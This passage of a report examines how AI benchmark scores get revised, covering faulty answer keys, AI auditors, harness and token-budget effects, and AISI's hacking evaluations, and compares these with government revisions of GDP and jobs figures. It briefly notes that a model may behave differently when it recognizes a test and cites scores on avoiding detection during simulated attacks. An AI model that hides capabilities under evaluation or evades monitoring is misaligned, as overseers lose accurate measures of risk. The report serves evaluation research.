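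A better judge can't correct for a wrong answer key. In 14 of the 100 cases, the fault was in the problem or its reference answer. One problem was to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, none with a number larger than 3. But (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that includes this pair. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the reference and marked GPT-5's answer wrong, while Omni-Judge, a weaker judge, accepted it.

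### Audits that check only failures

Many auditors begin with the questions that models fail. This is efficient, because wrong keys are common among them, but it finds wrongly rejected answers and misses wrongly accepted ones. If an audit finds r wrongly rejected answers and a wrongly accepted ones on a test of N questions, the score changes by

(r − a) / N.

An auditor who never looks at the passes has set a to zero in advance.

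Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 questions, but the grader rejected 60 correct answers and accepted 40 incorrect ones, so the true score is 72%. An auditor who reads only the failures will find the 60 and report 76%, which is four points too high, when the original score was only two points too low. Removing the 60 questions instead gives 700 out of 940, or 74.5%, which is still too high.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports some of the largest corrections of this kind. Experts examined 152 answers that graders had marked wrong on three public physics benchmarks, and found the model at fault in only four. After the researchers removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, average accuracy rose by 46 points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%. The old scores were clearly far too low, but the new ones may be too high, because the experts did not check the answers marked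 correct as closely. If 5% of those answers were wrong, a corrected score of 90% should be 85.5%.

The same bias appears in small checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models on statistics exams and reviewed the questions that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. If two models had matched a wrong key, it would not have reviewed that question.

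A model can match a wrong answer key by luck, by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it, or through contamination. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) suggested contamination as a reason models gave the keyed answer on some faulty questions. Programming benchmarks can also accept wrong answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes UTBoost, a project that adds tests to SWE-bench and has exposed incorrect fixes that the benchmark accepted.

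An auditor can avoid the bias by sampling questions without regard to how models did on them. *Are We Done with MMLU?* used a sample spread across subjects and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Experts reviewed the sample by hand to create a corrected set called MMLU-Redux. It also helps to review some of the questions that models passed along with those they failed. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this for a medical test. Its AI auditor received 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models had missed and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve had passed. The auditor was not told which group a question came from. Because the random sample was small, up to about 5% of the keys for the questions all twelve models passed could still be wrong even if all 60 sampled keys had been right.

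### AI models as auditors

AI models can read a whole benchmark quickly, and they find errors that people have missed, as they did in FrontierMath. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes another example, a December 1, 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. Yue and Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong for 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved.

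One question was about what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an imported entertainment system. The keyed answer was that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports. Of the 63 wrong keys, 34 were already in MMLU-Redux and 29 were new.

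Unanimous disagreement with a key among the models is a very reliable sign that the key is wrong, but it misses most wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions that Yue and Vance used, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of these. If the method also caught 40% of all wrong keys, and it found 63, then the set has about 157, or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the 6.49% from *Are We Done with MMLU?*, because that figure also counts unclear questions.

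A question that every model fails is much weaker evidence of a faulty key than one where nearly all the models also choose the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that all of them missed. The key was correct for most of these. But on seven of the questions, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of those the key or the options were faulty. Agreement among fewer models is weaker evidence. *From Small to Large* looked at 94 medical questions that all twelve models missed and on which at least eight gave the same answer. Its auditor rejected or questioned the key in 59 of them.

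The main risk is that an AI auditor will make a mistake that other models share and change the key to match it. Models learn from much of the same text, and the 2024 study found that they choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. After such a change, models that make the mistake gain a point and models that answer correctly lose one. The error is also harder to find, because the strongest models no longer fail the question. In the MMLU study, for example, replacing all 69 disputed keys with the models' answer would have been right in 61 cases and wrong in at least two, with six cases unknown. In one of the two wrong cases, no option was fully correct. In the other, experts preferred an answer that neither the key nor the models had given.

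A correction that leaves two wrong keys instead of 63 is worthwhile, but the results are likely to be worse where answers are a matter of taste. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched for errors in human judgments of paired chatbot responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 judgments as mistaken. When two models from other companies judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on only 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. An evaluator could therefore justify anything from 38 to 191 corrections, depending on which models they used and how many had to agree.

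AI audits can also waste experts' time. Durrett's *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) discusses a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to check published papers and announced 872 major errors. An astrophysicist who looked at a few of them quickly found that the AI had made mistakes. For example, it had flagged a claim that simulations match observations, which was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it.

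Some precautions for auditing an answer key take little effort. In *From Small to Large*, the auditor had to answer each question before judging the key, and it never saw the tested models' answers. It was still a single AI model, and the researchers released its verdicts for clinicians to check. Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest repairs but left the decisions to experts. Using an auditor from a different developer than the tested models would also help, although that can't remove mistakes that all models learned from the same sources.

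### When errors change rankings

A correction moves model B ahead of model A only if B's score rises relative to A's by more than A's original lead. Errors that affect all models equally therefore don't change rankings, however large they are. For example, removing questions that every model failed raises all the scores in the same proportion.

Yue and Vance found 61 wrong keys on questions where all twelve models agreed on a different answer. Correcting these keys adds about 1.1 points to every score, so it cannot change the models' ranking. Their method missed 51 other known errors. The models did not all disagree with those keys, so some may have gained from a wrong key while others lost. Unanimous disagreement is therefore a good way to find keys that make all scores too low, but it is likely to miss the ones that make a ranking wrong.

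| Audit | Questions examined | Faults found | Change in scores | Order of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath version 2 | AI-assisted review, then human review | 147 of 350 | GPT-5.5 up about 38 points on Tier 4, partly for other reasons | Similar |
| Zhai and colleagues, HLE-Verified | All 2,500 | 1,143 repaired, 689 unsettled | Up 7.8 to 11.5 points | Same on the full set |
| Ballon and colleagues, Omni-MATH-2 | All 4,428, but not the reference answers | 647 edited, 247 tagged | Depends on the judge | Changes with the judge |
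| Yue and Vance, MMLU | 69 where all models opposed the key | 63 wrong keys | Up about 1.1 points | Same |
| *From Small to Large* | 612, including some passes | 125 flagged | Up 2 to 3 points | Same, apart from one tie |

On HLE, the gaps between models were mostly larger than the differences in how much the repair raised their scores. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 7.1 points before the repair, but GPT-5.2 gained about two points more, which cut the lead to 4.9. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. Someone using HLE to compare models in a single field with many faulty questions could therefore have picked the wrong model, even though the overall ranking held.

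Corrections are most likely to change rankings when scores are close together. *Fantastic Bugs* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after a revision. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* mentions a similar reversal on a test of turning plain-language questions into database queries. Errors can also hide a difference between models. On the physics questions in HLE, the correction widened the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 from 0.25 points to three.

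Grader faults are especially likely to change how models rank, because they often depend on how a model writes its answer. A wrong answer key affects all models that give the same answer equally, but a grader that can't recognize unsimplified fractions penalizes only the models that leave fractions unsimplified, on every question where they do so.

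## What happens when the test setup understated or overstated what a model can do?

Even with a perfect answer key and grader, a score reflects only the responses the model gave under a particular setup. The evaluator chooses the harness, the amount of reasoning, the limits on tokens and attempts, and whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Each choice can change the same model's score. The evaluator has to re-run the model to measure the effect, then decide whether to replace the old score or report both.

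### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical human. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, which was surprisingly low for a model that had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

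OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI re-ran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. The official 7.8% came from a different, semi-private set of games, so comparing it with 38.3% would make the threefold gain look fivefold.

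ARC Prize had already looked for the causes of low scores. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff downloaded the logs of every public game the two models had played. Logs can show that a model keeps forgetting what it has learned, but only a second run with different settings can show whether the model or the harness is the cause.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

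| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores vary by 45 points depending on reasoning effort in the standard harness but by only about three in the other, probably because a model that remembers its earlier reasoning has less to work out on each move. The effect of reasoning effort in one harness therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be chance. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

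According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used a different harness for each model. With the standard harness for both, the gain is still very large, but it falls from 92 points to 55. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

### Token budgets, attempts and safeguards

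A limit on tokens matters most for long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect on hacking tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled human would take, and estimates each model's time horizon, here the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million.

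The difference is so large because the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour takes millions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

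AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a rule of thumb for hacking tasks, which is that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate. In symbols,

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + k · log₂(B / B₀),

where S is the success rate, B₀ the old budget, B the new one and k the gain per doubling. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 points, and a budget of 100 million would bring the model to roughly 35%. The rule must fail eventually, since no score can pass 100%. But *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models on two simulated networks, found the same pattern with no sign of a plateau.

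Extra attempts can also raise a score a great deal. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The 67% describes the model fairly only if its user can recognize the successful attempt. A hacker can see that an attack has worked, but someone who asks five times for the answer to a hard physics problem may get five different answers and have no way to tell which, if any, is right.

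McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested setups that could understate or overstate what a model can do. They gave six models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. After each submission, the model received either only confirmation that its answer had been saved or feedback on whether it was correct. With correctness feedback, the run ended at the first correct answer. Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks, and correctness feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. A score obtained with that feedback overstates what the model can do for someone who doesn't already know the answer. Larger budgets also helped on FrontierMath, though that result is based on only 12 problems.

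Safeguards can hide a capability almost completely. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its limits on hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hacking test with the safeguards on could therefore give the more capable model the lower score. That test measures what the public can get from the model, while a test with the safeguards off measures what the model could do for someone who had defeated them. A model may also perform differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

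### Was the first number wrong?

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was a reasonable measure for ARC Prize's purpose, which was to compare models through the same minimal interface. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI objected that evaluators should use the settings that customers use. The score was misleading for a company deciding whether to build a product on the model.

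However, the standard harness may not have been neutral even on ARC Prize's own terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, then Claude Opus 5's official 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from unequal conditions, and the comparison needed correcting. (OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't settle which model is better either, since it comes from the public games.)

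François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings are fair if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. Letting each company use its own settings makes comparisons less equal, which Chollet accepts if evaluators report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately and labels each one. This seems like the right solution, because neither result can substitute for the other.

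An older example shows how confusing it is when the labels are missing. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath's problems on the first attempt with the help of a Python tool. Epoch AI's own run gave 11%. Epoch AI could only guess at the reasons, which included a better harness, more computing power and a different selection of problems. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, later explained that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public could, and that it often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. Customers were better off with the 11%, since they had no way to get the higher performance. For a forecaster who wanted to know what AI companies could already do, the 32% was more informative. (Both figures predate the correction of FrontierMath's faulty problems.)

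The right label for a new number depends on what was wrong with the old setup, if anything.

| What happened | Status of the old number | Label for the new number |
|---|---|---|
| The setup did not work as the evaluator described it | Wrong as a result of the described test | Correction |
| The setup worked, and another one answers a different question | Still valid | Separate result, with its harness and settings |
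| The evaluator wanted the model's best performance, but the score was still rising when the run stopped | Lower bound | Revised estimate, with its token budget |
| The setup gave help that real users wouldn't have | Too high as a guide to real use | Separate result without the help |

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores over a range of budgets instead of one number. That would prevent many arguments of this kind, since readers could look up the score at the budget that matters to them. It would also make comparisons between old and new models fairer, because newer models gain more from large budgets and a small fixed budget can understate their lead.

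### Low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations

An understated mathematics score does little harm. An understated score on a dangerous-capability evaluation matters more, because a developer may use the low result to justify releasing a model or giving it lighter safeguards. These evaluations test whether a model could carry out something harmful, such as a cyberattack, or give serious help with it.

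OpenAI's policy on such risks, the Preparedness Framework, includes High and Critical thresholds for hacking ability. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra based on preliminary tests. It rated Astra as Critical in November.

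"We found no evidence of the capability" is a weaker statement than "the model lacks the capability." Suppose an evaluator tries a set of setups T, and R(s) is the hardest task that the model completes under setup s. The evaluator then knows only that the model can do at least

L = max R(s), over all s in T.

Trying another harness or a larger budget adds a setup to T, so the maximum can only rise or stay the same. The evaluator has to lower it only if an earlier success turns out to be spurious, for example because the model looked up the answer, the grader accepted a failed attack, or the test environment was easier to enter than it should have been.

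This argument applies to whether a model can do something at all. Its success rate can still fall on a second run by chance. Chance also limits what a series of failures can show, even when the setup stays the same. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

Later work can quickly overtake such a finding, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. AISI's result shows that Irregular's finding was not a limit on what the model could do. It doesn't mean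 that Irregular made a mistake, because the two organizations used different targets.

### Two dangerous-capability results that changed

A second run of AISI's tests, for example, produced a higher result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In April 2026 the model became the first to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

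Anthropic had supplied a different version of the model, so this isn't a correction. The rise from 3 to 6 successes is also weak evidence that the newer version was better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The three successes on Cooling Tower matter more for judging risk, because no model had succeeded on it before.

In the other example, AISI had published a trend in which models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months. It had limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and warned that this might make them look weaker than they were. With 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the published trend were steeper by the same amount, the doubling time would be about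 2.9 months, although the published trend covers a longer period.

AISI's re-estimate affects how urgently governments and companies should prepare, but AISI did not issue a new risk rating for any particular model with it. It did change its methods, and now tests at several token budgets and checks whether models are still reaching harder tasks when the budget runs out. A single run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in its earlier tests, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks and repeating each one.

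### The setup error in Zero Energy

A setup can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, in which the models had an advantage that AISI had not intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which simulates a company network with strong security. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find. The models started on an attacking machine without any login details, and their goal was to take control of the company's research systems.

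GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would lower its success rate from 100% to 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and stated that the results don't describe the public versions.

The unintended advantage came from a misconfigured router. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, a step AISI had meant to require. AISI compared this to a test that assumes an attacker already has a foothold in the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2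 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI disclosed the error in the same report as the results, described the access it gave, and left the success counts unchanged. It had little basis for adjusting them, because the records of these runs don't show how often the models would have broken in from outside. Measuring that requires new runs. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold separately. Until then, the accurate label for the result is "12 of 12 with a foothold".

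AISI kept its conclusion that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, with good reason. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed, so the error didn't make the test easy. The successful models also had to do original security research and build their own tools, which AISI had never seen in its earlier simulated networks. And the rating didn't depend on this test alone, since OpenAI's preliminary tests had already supported it in August.

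OpenAI's definition refers to an attack from start to finish, but the router error let the models skip part of the start. A model that can defeat the stronger inner defenses can probably get past the outer ones too, but these runs don't prove it. The runs are strong evidence of what the models can do once inside, but weaker evidence that the models meet the full definition.

AISI also described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true for the simulated network as it was configured, because the models had no internet access or human help, and a better harness or a larger budget might have made them faster or more capable. But the results aren't a floor for attacks on real companies, because AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, the software lacked recent security updates, and no security staff were watching for intruders. The absence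 of security staff seems to matter, since GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it had improved in other areas.

The planned tests could change the results in either direction. Removing the accidental foothold makes the network harder to break into, so the two Astra models' success rates could fall. Removing it is very unlikely to help GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI acknowledges that more time, more tokens or different prompts might. If GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded, OpenAI would have a reason to reconsider the model's High rating, even though the model would be the same.

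## How do statistical offices handle figures they expect to change?

AISI published its Zero Energy results knowing that its next tests might change them. Statistical offices also publish figures for growth and jobs every month knowing that the figures might change.

### Why offices publish early

A central bank needs recent figures to set monetary policy, while a researcher would rather wait for accurate ones. Carson and colleagues explain that a statistical office can serve both by publishing an early estimate and revising it later. The International Monetary Fund's guide to compiling growth figures, the *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* (2015), adds that if the official figure comes too late, other organizations will publish their own estimates, and users will have to choose between conflicting numbers. It also warns against publishing too early, because an estimate based on very incomplete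 data can mislead more than it informs.

An early figure can change because some businesses answer surveys late, and because tax records and annual surveys, which are more complete, arrive months or years afterwards. The office may also improve its methods or discover a mistake. The table shows the successive versions of two American figures.

| Version | Economic growth, last quarter of 2025 (annual rate) | Change in jobs, June 2025 |
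|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 1.4% (February 2026) | +147,000 (July 2025) |
| Second estimate | 0.7% (March 2026) | +14,000 (August 2025) |
| Third estimate | 0.5% (April 2026) | −13,000 (September 2025) |
| Annual update | 0.2% (September 2026) | −20,000 (February 2026) |

### One quarter of growth

Economic growth here means growth in inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has to extrapolate parts of its first GDP estimate. When Carson and colleagues described the process, these parts included foreign trade, business inventories and much of consumer spending on services. A month later, BEA replaced some of the extrapolations with customs and survey data.

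The second estimate of US GDP growth for the last quarter of 2025 was half the first. The third was lower still because BEA had reduced its figure for business investment, including inventories, according to Reuters' *US fourth-quarter GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5% rate* (2026). In its annual update in September, BEA then added tax, census and federal budget data that it did not have earlier. BEA (2026) had also announced method changes for the update, such as a new price index for software, so the final drop in the table may reflect both better data and new methods.

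According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to early 2026. The growth figure for one of those quarters, the first of 2025, changed from negative to positive. In March 2026, Fox Business' *US economic growth revised lower in fourth quarter* gave a contraction of 0.6%. By November, a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) showed growth of 0.1%.

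These changes look larger than they are, because an annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. A rate of 1.4% is about 0.35% in a single quarter, so the revision from 1.4% to 0.2% lowered estimated output by roughly 0.3%. Revisions can also raise an estimate. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4%, and the second estimate a month later was 4.3%.

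### One month of jobs

The jobs figure comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers. In 2025, only about 65% of respondents on average answered in time for the first estimate, compared with close to 90% for the second and third, according to USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst*. BLS also has to model the jobs that new firms create, because those firms take time to enter the sample. The monthly change is a small difference between two payroll totals of about 159 million people each. The figure for June 2025 fell by 167,000 over the four versions, or about 0.1% of all jobs.

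Once a year, BLS checks the survey against the unemployment-insurance records that employers file with the states, which cover about 97% of jobs. BLS's January report, *The Employment Situation* (2026), used these records to lower the seasonally adjusted job total for March 2025 by 898,000. Without seasonal adjustment, the cut was 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average annual revision of 0.2% over the previous ten years.

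The total for June 2025 fell even more, by 961,000, but June's monthly change fell by only 7,000. This is because BLS assumes the survey's error built up steadily over the year before the March count and spreads the revision across those months. For later months, it mostly adds the survey's own monthly changes to the new, lower total.

The June 2025 figure of −20,000 isn't final either. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the next annual revision at −79,000 for March 2026. If that estimate holds, BLS's final revision, due in February 2027, will lower the monthly change by roughly 7,000 for June and every other month in the year to March 2026.

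### The rules and the reasons for them

Carson and colleagues recommend that an office publish a short statement of when and why it revises, and then keep to a fixed schedule. Announcing revision dates well in advance protects users, and it also protects the office, because nobody can easily accuse the government of timing a revision to suit itself. The IMF's manual advises offices to consider the timing of budget debates when they draw up the schedule, but not to change it afterwards. BLS's *The Employment Situation*, published on August 1, 2025, gave the dates of the next monthly report and the preliminary annual revision, and the month of the final one.

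Offices should publish the causes and size of each revision so that users can judge whether it affects their conclusions. The August report attributed its revisions to late reports from employers and recalculated seasonal factors, and it warned that they were larger than normal. Carson and colleagues also want offices to remind users how much similar figures have been revised in the past, since that is the best guide to how reliable a new figure is.

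Preliminary figures need a clear mark, or users will take them as settled. BLS prints a "p" beside them, which is easy to miss and won't appear in a headline. The margin of error is also easy to miss. The first estimate for July 2025 was a gain of 73,000 jobs, with a margin of 136,000 either way (The Journalist's Resource), so the true figure could easily have been a loss.

When an office changes a definition, it should recalculate past years too, so that the new definition isn't mistaken for a change in the economy. In 1999 BEA began to count software as investment. This and similar improvements raised measured growth in the late 1990s by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and applying them only to new data would have made growth seem to speed up for no economic reason. Carson and colleagues suggest saving major method changes for a large revision every four to six years, because users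 have to update their databases and redo their analyses each time.

The old figures should stay available as well. BLS's *CES Vintage Data Information* provides every national jobs figure the agency has published since May 2003. People need these earlier figures to measure past revisions and to judge past decisions fairly, because the decision-makers had only the figures available at the time.

The IMF's manual advises statistical offices against holding back small revisions to keep a series looking stable, because the hidden changes can add up to a larger revision later, and users who find out will trust the office less. For its annual revision, BLS makes a reasonable compromise by publishing a preliminary estimate of the change months ahead but leaving the official series alone until the final count. For March 2025, Reuters reports that the preliminary revision was −911,000 and the final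 one −862,000. The year before, the two figures were −818,000 and −598,000, so changing the official series early would have meant changing it twice.

### Keeping corrections apart from scheduled revisions

Statistical offices can hold new data until the next scheduled release, but the IMF's manual tells them to correct a major mistake as soon as possible, with an extra release if necessary. Carson and colleagues add that the office must explain what happened, so that users can tell an honest mistake from deliberate misreporting.

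Carson and colleagues give the example of the Philippines, whose government announced that it had overstated its current account surplus for several years because it had undercounted imports. The government and the IMF explained that the error arose when officials had to start collecting import data from a large number of companies, and that it did not affect the country's reserves. Carson and colleagues believe this openness prevented a loss of confidence, but they don't offer any measurement of this.

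Offices also separate mistakes from routine revisions in their records, even when they publish both on the same day. BLS (2025) describes an error that had counted 16,000 railroad jobs twice. BLS removed those jobs before measuring the annual revision for March 2019, which came to −489,000 instead of −505,000. The smaller figure measures how far the survey had drifted from the full count while working as designed. Future surveys may drift by similar amounts, but the double counting won't recur once BLS has fixed it. Combining the two would have made the ordinary process look less accurate than it was, and could hide a series of mistakes among routine revisions.

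Statistical offices do not always label revisions and corrections consistently. The Census Bureau's *CPS Dataset Revision Archive Footnotes* (2026) announced a "corrected" file for the January 2026 household survey, which BLS uses to calculate unemployment. In this report's terms, the change was a planned revision, not a correction, because it brought in new population estimates that BLS had warned in February would come late. The Census Bureau kept the original file available, so users can still reproduce the figures BLS first published.

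### The dismissal of August 2025

BLS followed most of these rules in its report of August 1, 2025, when it lowered its estimates of job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000 and explained why. Later that day, President Donald Trump ordered the agency's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, fired, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune. Trump claimed without evidence that the numbers were "rigged" to make Republicans and himself look bad.

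The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before publication, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025). Hussein and Olson (2025), in *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support*, report that McEntarfer had support from both parties and that JD Vance and Marco Rubio voted to confirm her in 2024.

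The Washington Times (2025) lists several problems at BLS under McEntarfer, including inflation data posted 30 minutes early and an economist who shared undisclosed technical calculations with private-sector economists. A panel of experts raised concerns about the agency but found no dishonest motives. These were failures in how BLS released information, not cases of inventing it.

Later data are evidence against the accusation. If someone had artificially removed 258,000 jobs from the May and June estimates, the survey's total would have stayed too low, and the insurance records for March 2026 should have shown more jobs than the survey. The preliminary comparison found 79,000 fewer jobs in the records than in the survey. That comparison isn't final, and errors in other months could have hidden a manipulation.

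Openness made this check possible, but McEntarfer still lost her job. The 1884 law that established BLS gives the commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed", and good revision practice can't change that. Openness may have helped the agency, though. BLS went on to publish unwelcome revisions, including one in February 2026 that cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The White House withdrew its first nominee to replace McEntarfer, and the American Statistical Association thinks critical press coverage probably contributed to the withdrawal. At least 86 news outlets covered the firing in the first four days. When the Department of Agriculture forced out the head of its own statistical agency in 2018, the association found barely half a dozen articles about it.

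The episode is weaker evidence of how revisions affect public trust. McEntarfer's predecessor, who had led BLS under Trump, argued that the firing would undermine confidence in the data, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Trump's Former Jobs Data Chief Decries Firing of His Successor* (2025). That argument is about the firing, but revisions alone had already caused suspicion in 2024, when some Republican lawmakers suggested that BLS had manipulated the numbers after it announced the preliminary cut of 818,000 jobs.

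Specialists seem to have kept trusting the figures. On the day of the firing, Stephen Miran, who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, treated the weak numbers as real and blamed them partly on uncertainty about tariffs and the president's spending bill. But these are the reactions of politicians and economists. Measuring the effect on the public would require running the same poll before and after a revision, preferably a revision that no politician had attacked.

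### Where the analogy with AI tests breaks down

A jobs estimate can be revised toward a nearly complete count. BLS cautions that this count has its own errors, but it is much fuller than the survey, and users know when to expect it. No such count exists for what an AI model can do. Even with a perfect answer key, a better harness or a larger token budget may raise the score again, and nobody can say which improvement will be the last. An AI result therefore rarely moves toward a final value, though it can be provisional until a particular piece of work is done, such as AISI's planned runs without the accidental foothold.

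GDP also has a fairly stable definition, and when the definition changes, BEA can recalculate decades of figures from its records. An evaluator can similarly re-grade stored responses, but re-running old models costs money and may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn them.

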